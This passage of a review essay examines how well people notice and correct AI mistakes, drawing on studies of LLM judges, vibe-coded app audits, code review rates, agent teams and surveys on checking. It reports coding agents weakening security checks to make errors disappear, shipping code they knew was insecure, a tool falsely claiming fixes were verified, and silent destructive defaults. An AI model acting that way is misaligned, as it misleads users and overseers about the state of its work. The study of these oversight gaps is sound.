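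A model judged whether each revision had resolved the problem. Its judgments matched those of human annotators well on the planted mistakes but poorly on the real conversations. For the real conversations, it checked whether the revision had done what the user asked, which favours revisions written with access to the user's comment, even if the user was mistaken. The results for planted mistakes are therefore stronger evidence.

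The researchers also gave the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, pairs of revisions in which only the one written with feedback had resolved the problem, and asked it to choose the better one. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the corrected answer in 55 percent of cases with planted mistakes and 34 percent of cases from real conversations. In the rest, it chose the uncorrected answer or called a tie. The researchers found that the judge tended to favour changes in style, and that models were worse at judging mistakes they couldn't repair alone.

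This matters for training because developers often use models to judge which answers to reward, and such a model could discard corrections that only users had supplied. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to apply to training, but they only revised answers and didn't train a model on the feedback.

Corrections are also limited to the mistakes users notice, so a developer who trains mainly on complaints will tend to remove obvious mistakes and leave the ones that are hard to spot. In the invented example above, removing five obvious mistakes lowered the detection rate from 60 to 50 percent. Late complaints, such as a salon owner's report of a double booking, would help the developer find mistakes that users missed at first.

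### Fewer mistakes or more visible ones?

The figures for LLaVA partly support the objection that developers should concentrate on making fewer mistakes, since a mistake that never happens doesn't need to be caught. The table below combines LLaVA's error rate on the test questions with the share of false sentences that people missed. The two measures come from different tasks, so the results are only a rough guide.

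| Version of LLaVA | Wrong per 100 | Share missed | Wrong and missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.3 | 30.0% | 11.8 |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 22.7 | 40.0% | 9.1 |
| With the adaptive penalty | 21.0 | 22.8% | 4.8 |

Training for accuracy alone left users better off, even though they noticed a smaller share of the mistakes. Detection rate by itself is therefore a poor goal, since a model could raise it by making additional silly mistakes. But adding the penalty cut the number of missed mistakes by almost half again, nearly all because mistakes were easier to see rather than less frequent. Users have to catch whatever mistakes remain, and training only for accuracy can make those harder to find.

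The objection is stronger when making mistakes easier to see also makes the model less accurate. A model that gets 40 problems in 100 wrong, as Kirchner and colleagues' checkable model did, leaves fewer missed mistakes than one that gets 20 wrong only if people miss less than half as large a share of its mistakes. Even then, the user has to deal with more wrong answers. A legibility tax that large would rarely be justified, except where a missed mistake does far more harm than a noticed one.

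How visible a mistake is also depends on who is looking. The volunteers who sorted obvious mistakes from elusive ones were judging photographs, which almost anyone can do. A clearer program might help a programmer find a missing access rule, but the salon owner still couldn't read the program. To help her, a developer would have to measure which mistakes non-programmers notice when they use a finished app, and penalise the ones they miss. If no salon owner ever noticed a missing access rule, a would be 0 and the mistake would carry the full weight of 1.

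## Observation of products in use and case reports

Researchers who watch people use products in ordinary life seldom know which outputs are wrong, so they have to rely on traces of checking, such as a question typed into a chat, a reviewer's comment on some code or a judge's ruling about a false citation. If the salon owner makes a test booking on her phone and is satisfied, she leaves no trace. However, these studies observe real work, with mistakes that nobody planted.

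### What users ask once the app appears

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January, each with several exchanges. A model recorded whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours, such as giving examples or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, meaning an app, a document, a piece of code or something similar. Users behaved differently in those conversations:

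| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Giving examples | +13.4 points |
| Refining the result over several turns | +9.7 points |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

When Claude produced artifacts, users said more about what they wanted but questioned the results less. One would expect more questioning, because users refined artifacts more often than other outputs, and across the whole sample, users who refined a result were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. Perhaps they were mostly asking for changes, such as a larger calendar, without asking whether the calendar worked.

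Anthropic offers three explanations. Artifacts may look so finished that users see no need to question them. They may also tend to involve tasks where looks or function matter more than facts. Or users may check them outside the chat, by running the code, trying the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

The last explanation is a serious alternative to the first. A salon owner can check her booking app better by trying to book something than by asking Claude a question, but Anthropic's method would still count her as someone who didn't evaluate the result. The report also can't show how many mistakes users missed, because nobody determined which of Claude's outputs were wrong. It also left out people who took the first answer and left, who may have checked the least.

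Requests for approval produce a clearer record, because the user has to answer them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, approved 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39 percent of plans. It also reports that paid testers stopped only 13.6 percent of the dangerous actions that researchers had planted. Most single actions are presumably harmless, so the 97 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless. The testers' result is harder to excuse, although they weren't working on their own projects.

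### What remained in published apps

When someone puts an app online, she has finished whatever checking she will do before other people use it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined what was still wrong with vibe-coded apps already online. "Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to a model, which writes nearly all the code.

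The researchers searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, for traces of two tools. Claude Code leaves a settings folder, and the app builder Lovable leaves its name in the web page. They found 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after they removed trivial programs, tutorials and the like. They then kept only the 9,041 projects in which a model had written the first version and at least 90 percent of both the saved changes and the lines of code.

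The last rule excludes projects in which people rewrote much of the code themselves, so the makers of the remaining apps must have made most of their corrections, if any, by prompting. Some of them were probably professional programmers, and the study doesn't separate them from people like the salon owner.

Almost all the projects were web apps, and 984 of those were live on the internet. The researchers chose 200 of the live apps at random and had two coding agents audit them. Each agent audited every app with two different sets of security instructions. The researchers then checked the findings themselves and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 apps, or 91 percent. They rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity.

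| Most common kinds | What goes wrong | Apps affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | The app doesn't properly check what a user may see or change | 64% |
| Injection | The app lets text from outside act as part of a command or page | 54% |
| Authentication failures | The app doesn't properly check who the user is | 51.5% |

The missing rule in the salon's booking app belongs in the first row. Deng and colleagues traced 55.5 percent of the vulnerabilities to requirements like this one, which the user hadn't stated and the agent didn't add. Leaving them out often had no visible effect, as with the stored passwords described earlier.

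A further 8.4 percent came from repairs in which the agent got something that had visibly stopped working to work again by weakening a security check. In one app, an error prevented people from logging in, and the agent added a second way to log in that bypassed the failing check. Whoever reported the error would have seen it disappear. The error formula used earlier counts such a repair as a success, even though it replaces a visible failure with a defect that the user has no sign of.

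The study has no comparison group of apps that people wrote by hand, so we can't conclude from the 91 percent that models write less secure apps than programmers do. It also didn't count how many of the apps had been attacked, so we don't know how often the vulnerabilities led to break-ins. All the apps had publicly available code, and apps with private code might be more or less secure.

### How far a machine audit can replace the user

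If a user can't check security herself, she might ask an agent to do it. The agents in this study produced 11,150 reports of possible vulnerabilities, which the researchers reduced to 2,125 candidates by merging duplicates. Another agent then tried to show that each vulnerability was real, which removed most of the false alarms and left 1,287 candidates. Two researchers reviewed these and rejected 101, so only 56 percent of the 2,125 candidates were confirmed.

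That is a fairly good result for a machine, but people with security expertise still made the final judgement. A salon owner with a list of a dozen possible vulnerabilities wouldn't know which were real. She could ask the tool to fix all of them, but it might break something that worked.

The agents seem to have missed little. Two outside security researchers audited 20 of the apps and found nothing the agents had missed. That is a small sample, and Deng and colleagues calculate that the true miss rate could still be as high as 15 percent. In a practice app with known vulnerabilities, the agents found 95.7 percent of them. Claude Code was one of the auditors and had also written many of the apps, so it might have overlooked the kinds of mistake it makes itself. Using a second company's agent reduces this risk, though models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

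Deng and colleagues also tested what a user can achieve just by changing her request. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, the vulnerability came back in 25.7 percent of runs. The other requests gave these results:

| Request | Runs in which the vulnerability came back |
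|---|---|
| Short request | 25.7% |
| Short request, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Short request, plus "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The salon owner could easily ask for a production-ready app, and doing so would apparently help. Asking the agent to review its work made little difference. The detailed instructions may have done harm because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a vulnerability, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning or comment instead of fixing the problem, which leaves the repair to a user who may not understand the warning.

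### A teacher corrects an app without reading its code

Users have a better chance of correcting mistakes that they can see by trying out a generated app. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software development, built an app for managing school trips. She wrote most of a detailed description in Romanian, and Google AI Studio, which turns such descriptions into apps, produced the first version in about seven minutes.

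The app looked impressive but was full of mistakes. The calendar blocked birth dates before 2013, but users could type them in by hand, and could even enter dates in the future. In one table, the headings had shifted one column to the left, so the figures appeared under the wrong headings. The app also accepted a trip to a monastery in the year 1, which anyone can see is wrong without reading code.

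Mancas and Mancas (2026) give a full account of the corrections in *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*. They sent the tool a list of more than twenty bugs, along with requests for improvements and some general rules. The tool replied that everything was "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". They tested every item anyway and found that the app still accepted impossible birth dates and produced backup files that wouldn't open. They sent two more lists, each shorter than the last. The repairs made in response to the third list passed their tests, except for one copying feature that they decided they could do without. They then retested the whole app, found no new bugs and gave it to the teacher's colleagues.

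This is good evidence that a non-programmer can find and repair many mistakes by trying an app and describing what is wrong. She knew how schools, classes and trips work, so she could tell when the app got them wrong. She also patiently tested each repair instead of believing the tool's reply.

But testing and correcting the app took more than 56 hours. The final retest alone took more than 20 and showed only that no further repairs were needed. The tool's own work took 3 hours and 19 minutes. For comparison, the teacher's co-author, Christian Mancas, had built a similar app by hand in about four hours. The comparison is loose because his four hours covered development and the 56 were mostly testing, but it suggests that a user with a database specialist at hand might do better to ask the specialist to build the app.

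The specialist also helped with the corrections, adding four technical requirements to the original description and doing about a fifth of the debugging. When he examined the database design that the app could export, he found that deleting a single county would also delete its towns and schools, along with their classes and every trip those classes had organised. The tool had added this behaviour unprompted and without notice. The teacher might have discovered it if she had had a reason to delete a county.

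Mancas and Mancas conclude that even non-developers can obtain a bug-free app in this way. One app, evaluated by the people who made it, is too little evidence for that conclusion. They tested the database and the app's functions but not its security, although the app is meant to store children's names and dates of birth.

### Twice the output, with no more of it reversed

At most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague can examine and approve before the change takes effect. If the change causes problems later, someone can *revert* it, restoring the earlier code.

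*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, AI was writing about 90 percent of them. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly.

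If AI had filled the company's programs with obvious faults, developers would probably have reverted a larger share of its changes. He and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on people to correct a mostly correct model, at least when those people are professionals with colleagues and automated tests.

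A revert rate misses many problems. Developers revert only the mistakes they notice, so a missing access rule, for example, isn't counted until it causes trouble. They may also fix a mistake with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Code that works may also be kept even though it is so tangled that every later change takes longer.

The share of changes that are reverted can also stay flat while the number of mistakes grows. If a company makes 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20, then makes 2,000 and reverts 40, the rate is 2 percent both times, but its customers encounter twice as many bad changes. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company they studied, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so developers were reverting more changes even though the share fell.

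The number of pull requests that fixed bugs rose even faster, by a factor of 2.6. The researchers didn't have the company's records of reported problems, so they couldn't tell whether these pull requests fixed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

Meanwhile, people were checking less of the code:

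| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| An AI reviewer examined the change | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Because there were many more pull requests afterward, the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many without comment but wrote about as many comments as before.

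The data fit two explanations for the steady revert rate. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, so this human attention was no longer needed. Or, with fewer people looking closely, mistakes may have gone unnoticed and so were never reverted. An outside team could test this by auditing a random sample of old and new changes for defects, as Deng and colleagues did with apps.

The decline in attention extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46 percent for those without. Since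 the rate fell for both groups, reviewers weren't only giving less scrutiny to code labelled as AI-written. However, some of the pull requests without signs of AI use may have contained unlabelled AI-written code.

### One scientist and a team of agents

Company records show who approved a change but seldom who first noticed a mistake. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept a much fuller record of one scientist working with a team of AI agents to study films of tiny crystals at an X-ray facility. A coordinating agent passed the scientist's instructions to four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and visualised the results.

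The team ran three experiments over more than 50 hours. A model then reviewed every message to identify who introduced each mistake, who caught it and who repaired it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections in the record | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Corrections that began with the scientist | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Specialist agents' errors that the scientist caught | 12% | 12% | 26% |
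| Coordinating agent's errors that the scientist caught | 23% | 5% | 17% |
| Repairs that the scientist made | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The record contains only the mistakes that somebody caught, so these percentages aren't detection rates. If any mistakes went unnoticed, the scientist caught a smaller share of all the mistakes than these percentages. A low percentage doesn't mean that the scientist was careless, because the agents often caught a mistake first.

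It mattered that the scientist caught errors, because the agents sometimes checked the wrong thing. In the third experiment, the scientist wanted to allow measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The coordinating agent confirmed that the program had this setting. But the scientist saw from a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid with steps of 0.05 millimetres, so the setting was having no effect. One of the specialists then found and fixed the fault in the program.

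The scientist found other mistakes in the same way, by seeing that pictures of the results made no physical sense. The salon owner does something similar when she notices that a half-hour slot is too short for colouring hair. Neither needs to understand the code, but the scientist does need to understand X-ray scattering.

The scientist could also leave almost all the repairs to the agents, which had access to the code and the instrument's records, and could check a repair by looking at the next plot. Noticing a mistake was therefore far more valuable to the scientist than to the imagined salon owner, who couldn't tell whether a repair had worked.

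The agents also corrected the scientist. The record lists 21 errors by the scientist, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught 19 of them.

These results come from one scientist at one instrument, and a model classified which messages were corrections. A person reviewed 21 of the correction histories and agreed with 18. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

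### Invented cases in court

Checking whether a cited case exists is one of the easiest checks a lawyer can make, yet people still file documents with citations that a model invented. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it contained about 712 cases at the end of December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a vendor that consulted it two days later.

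The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with a model's help, or how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing. The growth must partly reflect wider use of AI, and judges may also have become more suspicious. Some people in the database may have been representing themselves, so the cases may not all be professional failures.

The list is also biased towards invented cases, because a judge can prove that a case doesn't exist. When a model cites a real case for a point the court never decided, the error is harder to establish and easier to blame on the lawyer's misreading. Mistakes of that kind could be more common than invented cases and still appear less often in the list.

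Even so, the cases show that professionals can skip a check that is quick, reliable and within their competence. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Scott Schlegel, a judge and member of the American Bar Association's AI task force, says that too many lawyers still don't understand the technology's limits. His advice is to "just do your job and read the cases." AFP adds that time pressure makes the problem worse.

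If a lawyer doesn't read the cases a model cites, the opposing lawyer may, and gains by exposing a false citation. The salon owner's app has no opponent to check it. The person with the strongest reason to look for its missing access rule is someone who wants the customer list and won't report the problem.

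## Surveys and interviews: what people say they check

A court's ruling on an invented citation seldom explains why the lawyer didn't look the case up. Researchers can ask people for their reasons in surveys and interviews, and can also reach users whose checks leave no record, such as a salon owner who tries out her booking app on her phone.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2 percent said it never does. Users and non-users gave similar answers.

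The researchers also asked, in an open question, whether people check the results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75 percent said they check at least sometimes. This includes 13 percent who said they always check and 28 percent who said yes without saying how often. Another 24 percent said they check rarely or never.

Many people check because they have seen the model make mistakes. Others check because the topic is important, a client will read the result, or a mistake would make them look stupid. In about a quarter of the answers, people said they compare the output with other sources, usually through a search engine. A few ask an expert or a second AI tool.

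Many people who don't check AI output use AI only for fun, or trust it because "it has access to the entire internet". One person wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew, much like Bainbridge's operators, who stop monitoring a system that has long worked acceptably.

Eleven percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) similarly described following "my gut instinct". Checking only when something seems wrong saves time, but Kelley and colleagues point out that it fails when the only errors are hard to spot. For example, the salon owner would see nothing suspicious in a booking app with a missing access rule.

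### Warnings and advice

Kelley and colleagues also showed people possible messages about AI and asked them to highlight the words they liked or disliked. About 1.5 times as many people liked "AI can make mistakes" as disliked it, while four times as many liked "Verify the results" as disliked it. People clearly preferred being told what to do over being warned. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, recommend specific advice on checking instead of vague warnings that appear with every answer.

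"Verify the results" is vague, and some people asked how to do that. We also can't tell from their preferences which message would help them catch more mistakes. In Kamei and colleagues' experiment, people tended to prefer written explanations that didn't improve their accuracy.

### How the question changes the answer

Estimates of how many people always check vary widely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reported 38 percent, and Kelley and colleagues reported 13 percent. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Only 14 said they always check, 39 said they never do, and the rest fell in between.

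The wording of the questions probably explains much of the variation. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as looking for more information online or talking to an expert. Few people would take all seven steps for every answer.

A looser definition of checking gives a much higher figure. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), 93 to 100 percent of students who used a model, depending on the assignment, reported some form of checking. The most consistently used method was "manual reasoning", which could mean working through the problem again or just reading the answer and deciding it made sense.

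### Builders who can't read the code

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting, to find out whether those who know less about programming are also less aware of the risks. They surveyed 54 people without programming training, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. The table shows each group's median agreement with some of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

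| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If an error occurs, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
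| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups differed significantly only on the last two statements. Non-developers were as aware of the risks as professionals, but had more trouble dealing with mistakes. About 45 percent of professionals said they always check the code before using it. The only people who said they never check were non-developers.

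All three groups tended to agree that they test or review the code carefully, but they may not mean the same thing. The salon owner could honestly choose 4 after booking three appointments and looking at the calendar, and a professional could choose 4 after reading the code and trying to break it.

Fawzy and colleagues found that people who spent more time coding without AI checked AI-written code somewhat more often. People who had used AI coding tools for longer, or for more hours a week, didn't check more often. This agrees with *Looks Fine to Me*, where programming skill seemed to help people find defects but frequent use of agents didn't.

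Professionals may also check more because they have more to lose. Of the professionals, 69 percent used these tools for work, compared with 28 percent of non-developers, who more often built things as a hobby. The groups are also a little uncertain, because 25 of the 96 people whom the researchers could match to an earlier questionnaire had put themselves in a different group about four weeks before.

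An earlier review by the same team, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe's *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), is more alarming. The team searched 101 blogs, forums and articles and collected 518 short accounts of building software by prompting. Of the 132 accounts that concerned checking, 36 percent described skipping it, 29 percent testing or editing the code by hand, 18 percent trusting the code without checking, and 10 percent leaving the checking to the AI.

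These percentages can't show how common each habit is. The team looked for accounts of people who did little or no review, and excluded experienced developers who checked carefully. Some accounts also came from writers commenting on what other people do. For instance, the team counted a general remark that businesses often trust AI-written code as an example of uncritical trust.

The review is more useful for describing what people do when they can't debug. They paste the error message back into the tool and try whatever it suggests. This can work for a visible failure, but a silent defect produces no message to paste. Asking the tool to look for silent defects isn't reliable, since the agents in *FeatureArc* rarely noticed their own earlier errors.

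### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Office workers seem to check less when they expect the AI to do a task well. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly to describe tasks they had done with it. They gave 936 usable examples and said they had thought critically in 59 percent of them.

For each task, people rated their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task without it, both on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds that they reported thinking critically, while each extra point of self-confidence raised those odds by about 30 percent. For a task with a 60 percent chance of someone reporting critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower that chance to about 43 percent, and one more point of self-confidence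 would raise it to about 66 percent.

People also compared the effort of evaluating ideas and checking quality with and without AI. They reported less effort when they were more confident in the AI and slightly more effort when they were more confident in themselves. Less effort could mean that the AI made evaluation easier or that people did less of it. Lee and colleagues say participants occasionally confused less effort in using the AI with less effort in critical thinking, often when they were satisfied with its answer.

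Besides checking for mistakes, "critical thinking" included setting a goal, improving a prompt and changing the tone of an email. Still, 114 people described comparing the AI's information with outside sources, and 125 described testing the output against clear criteria, such as whether a program ran.

The results don't show that confidence in the AI causes people to check less. People may also be right to check less on tasks the AI does well, since checking can be more trouble than the errors it prevents. Confidence in the AI is a problem when it exceeds the AI's reliability, which the survey didn't measure.

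People also described what kept them from thinking critically:

| Barrier | People who mentioned it, out of 319 |
|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| They couldn't get the AI to improve its response | 72 |
| They couldn't judge the response | 58 |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| They didn't have time | 44 |
| It wasn't part of their job | 11 |

A sales representative who risked being fired for missing a daily quota used AI to save time. Someone who wrote marketing pages left the checking to another part of the team. One worker received negative feedback on a document that ChatGPT had helped her write, but didn't know how she could have improved it.

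We can't conclude from the counts that repairing a response is harder than judging it, because workers remember errors that the AI wouldn't fix but can't report errors they never noticed.

### What an honest answer leaves out

People can truthfully say that they check a model's output and still miss many of its errors. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked more than 90 percent of the time, and could have truthfully said so in a survey, but they noticed fewer than half of the silent defects.

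Most surveys cover only how often people check outputs, but the detection rate also depends on how many mistakes they find when they check. If we leave aside mistakes that people notice by chance, the detection rate is the share of wrong outputs they check multiplied by the share of mistakes they find in those outputs. A user who checks 75 percent of wrong outputs and finds 40 percent of the mistakes in them has a detection rate of 30 percent. Checking every output would raise her rate to only 40 percent, while doubling the share of mistakes she finds when she checks would raise it to 60 percent.

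People may also not notice when they forget to check, since they have no memory of a check they didn't make. In most cases where participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed a defect, they were highly confident afterward.

Warren and colleagues found that people's confidence in their ability to judge a chatbot's answers can differ greatly from how well they do it. In their survey, 79 percent of people were at least moderately confident that they could judge the answers' accuracy. The researchers then showed a separate sample of 5,151 users one answer each, about gardening, physics or medicine. One wrong answer gave the acceleration of a 2-kilogram block under a force of 4 newtons as 8 instead of 2, because it multiplied the force by the mass rather than dividing.

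On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. They had no personal stake in the answers, and average ratings don't show how often people caught wrong ones. But such a small gap suggests most people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, or didn't try.

People often say they take more care when the stakes are high, and these participants did rate medical answers as less accurate than the others. But among those who also saw how confident the chatbot was, the researchers found no sign that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones on medicine than on other topics. They were warier of medical answers in general, but they would still need to check individual answers to find the errors.

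Survey answers about checking sources also differ from observed behavior. Warren and colleagues' respondents named reviewing the AI's sources as one of their most common checks. But *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found low rates of reference use in each of several chatbots. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22 percent of references and clicked about 12 percent. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never opened a source link. Some people may check answers elsewhere, but one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she probably wouldn't check sources when in a rush.

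Surveys are also a poor guide to what makes people check. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 mostly young, frequent chatbot users. Two-thirds said they double-check information before acting on it, and those who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say so. Lee and colleagues likewise found that critical thinking was not linked to general trust in AI, but was linked to confidence in the AI on a particular task.

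In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people did instead of asking them, because earlier self-reports had been unreliable. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and used a browser extension to log the websites each person visited. Some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether someone checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, including their trust in chatbots, rather than on the particular answer.

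That finding conflicts with people's reports that they check answers that look wrong. It may also conflict with Pyae's result, although general trust and a single survey question are crude measures. The experiment used trivia questions that paid ten pence each, so it can't show whether people would be more selective with questions about a lease or a medicine.

The logs also raise doubts about ordinary web search, the check that people mention most often. Participants who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web didn't. A survey would have counted both groups as people who check. People may have searched most on the questions they found hardest, which would make searching look less useful than it is.
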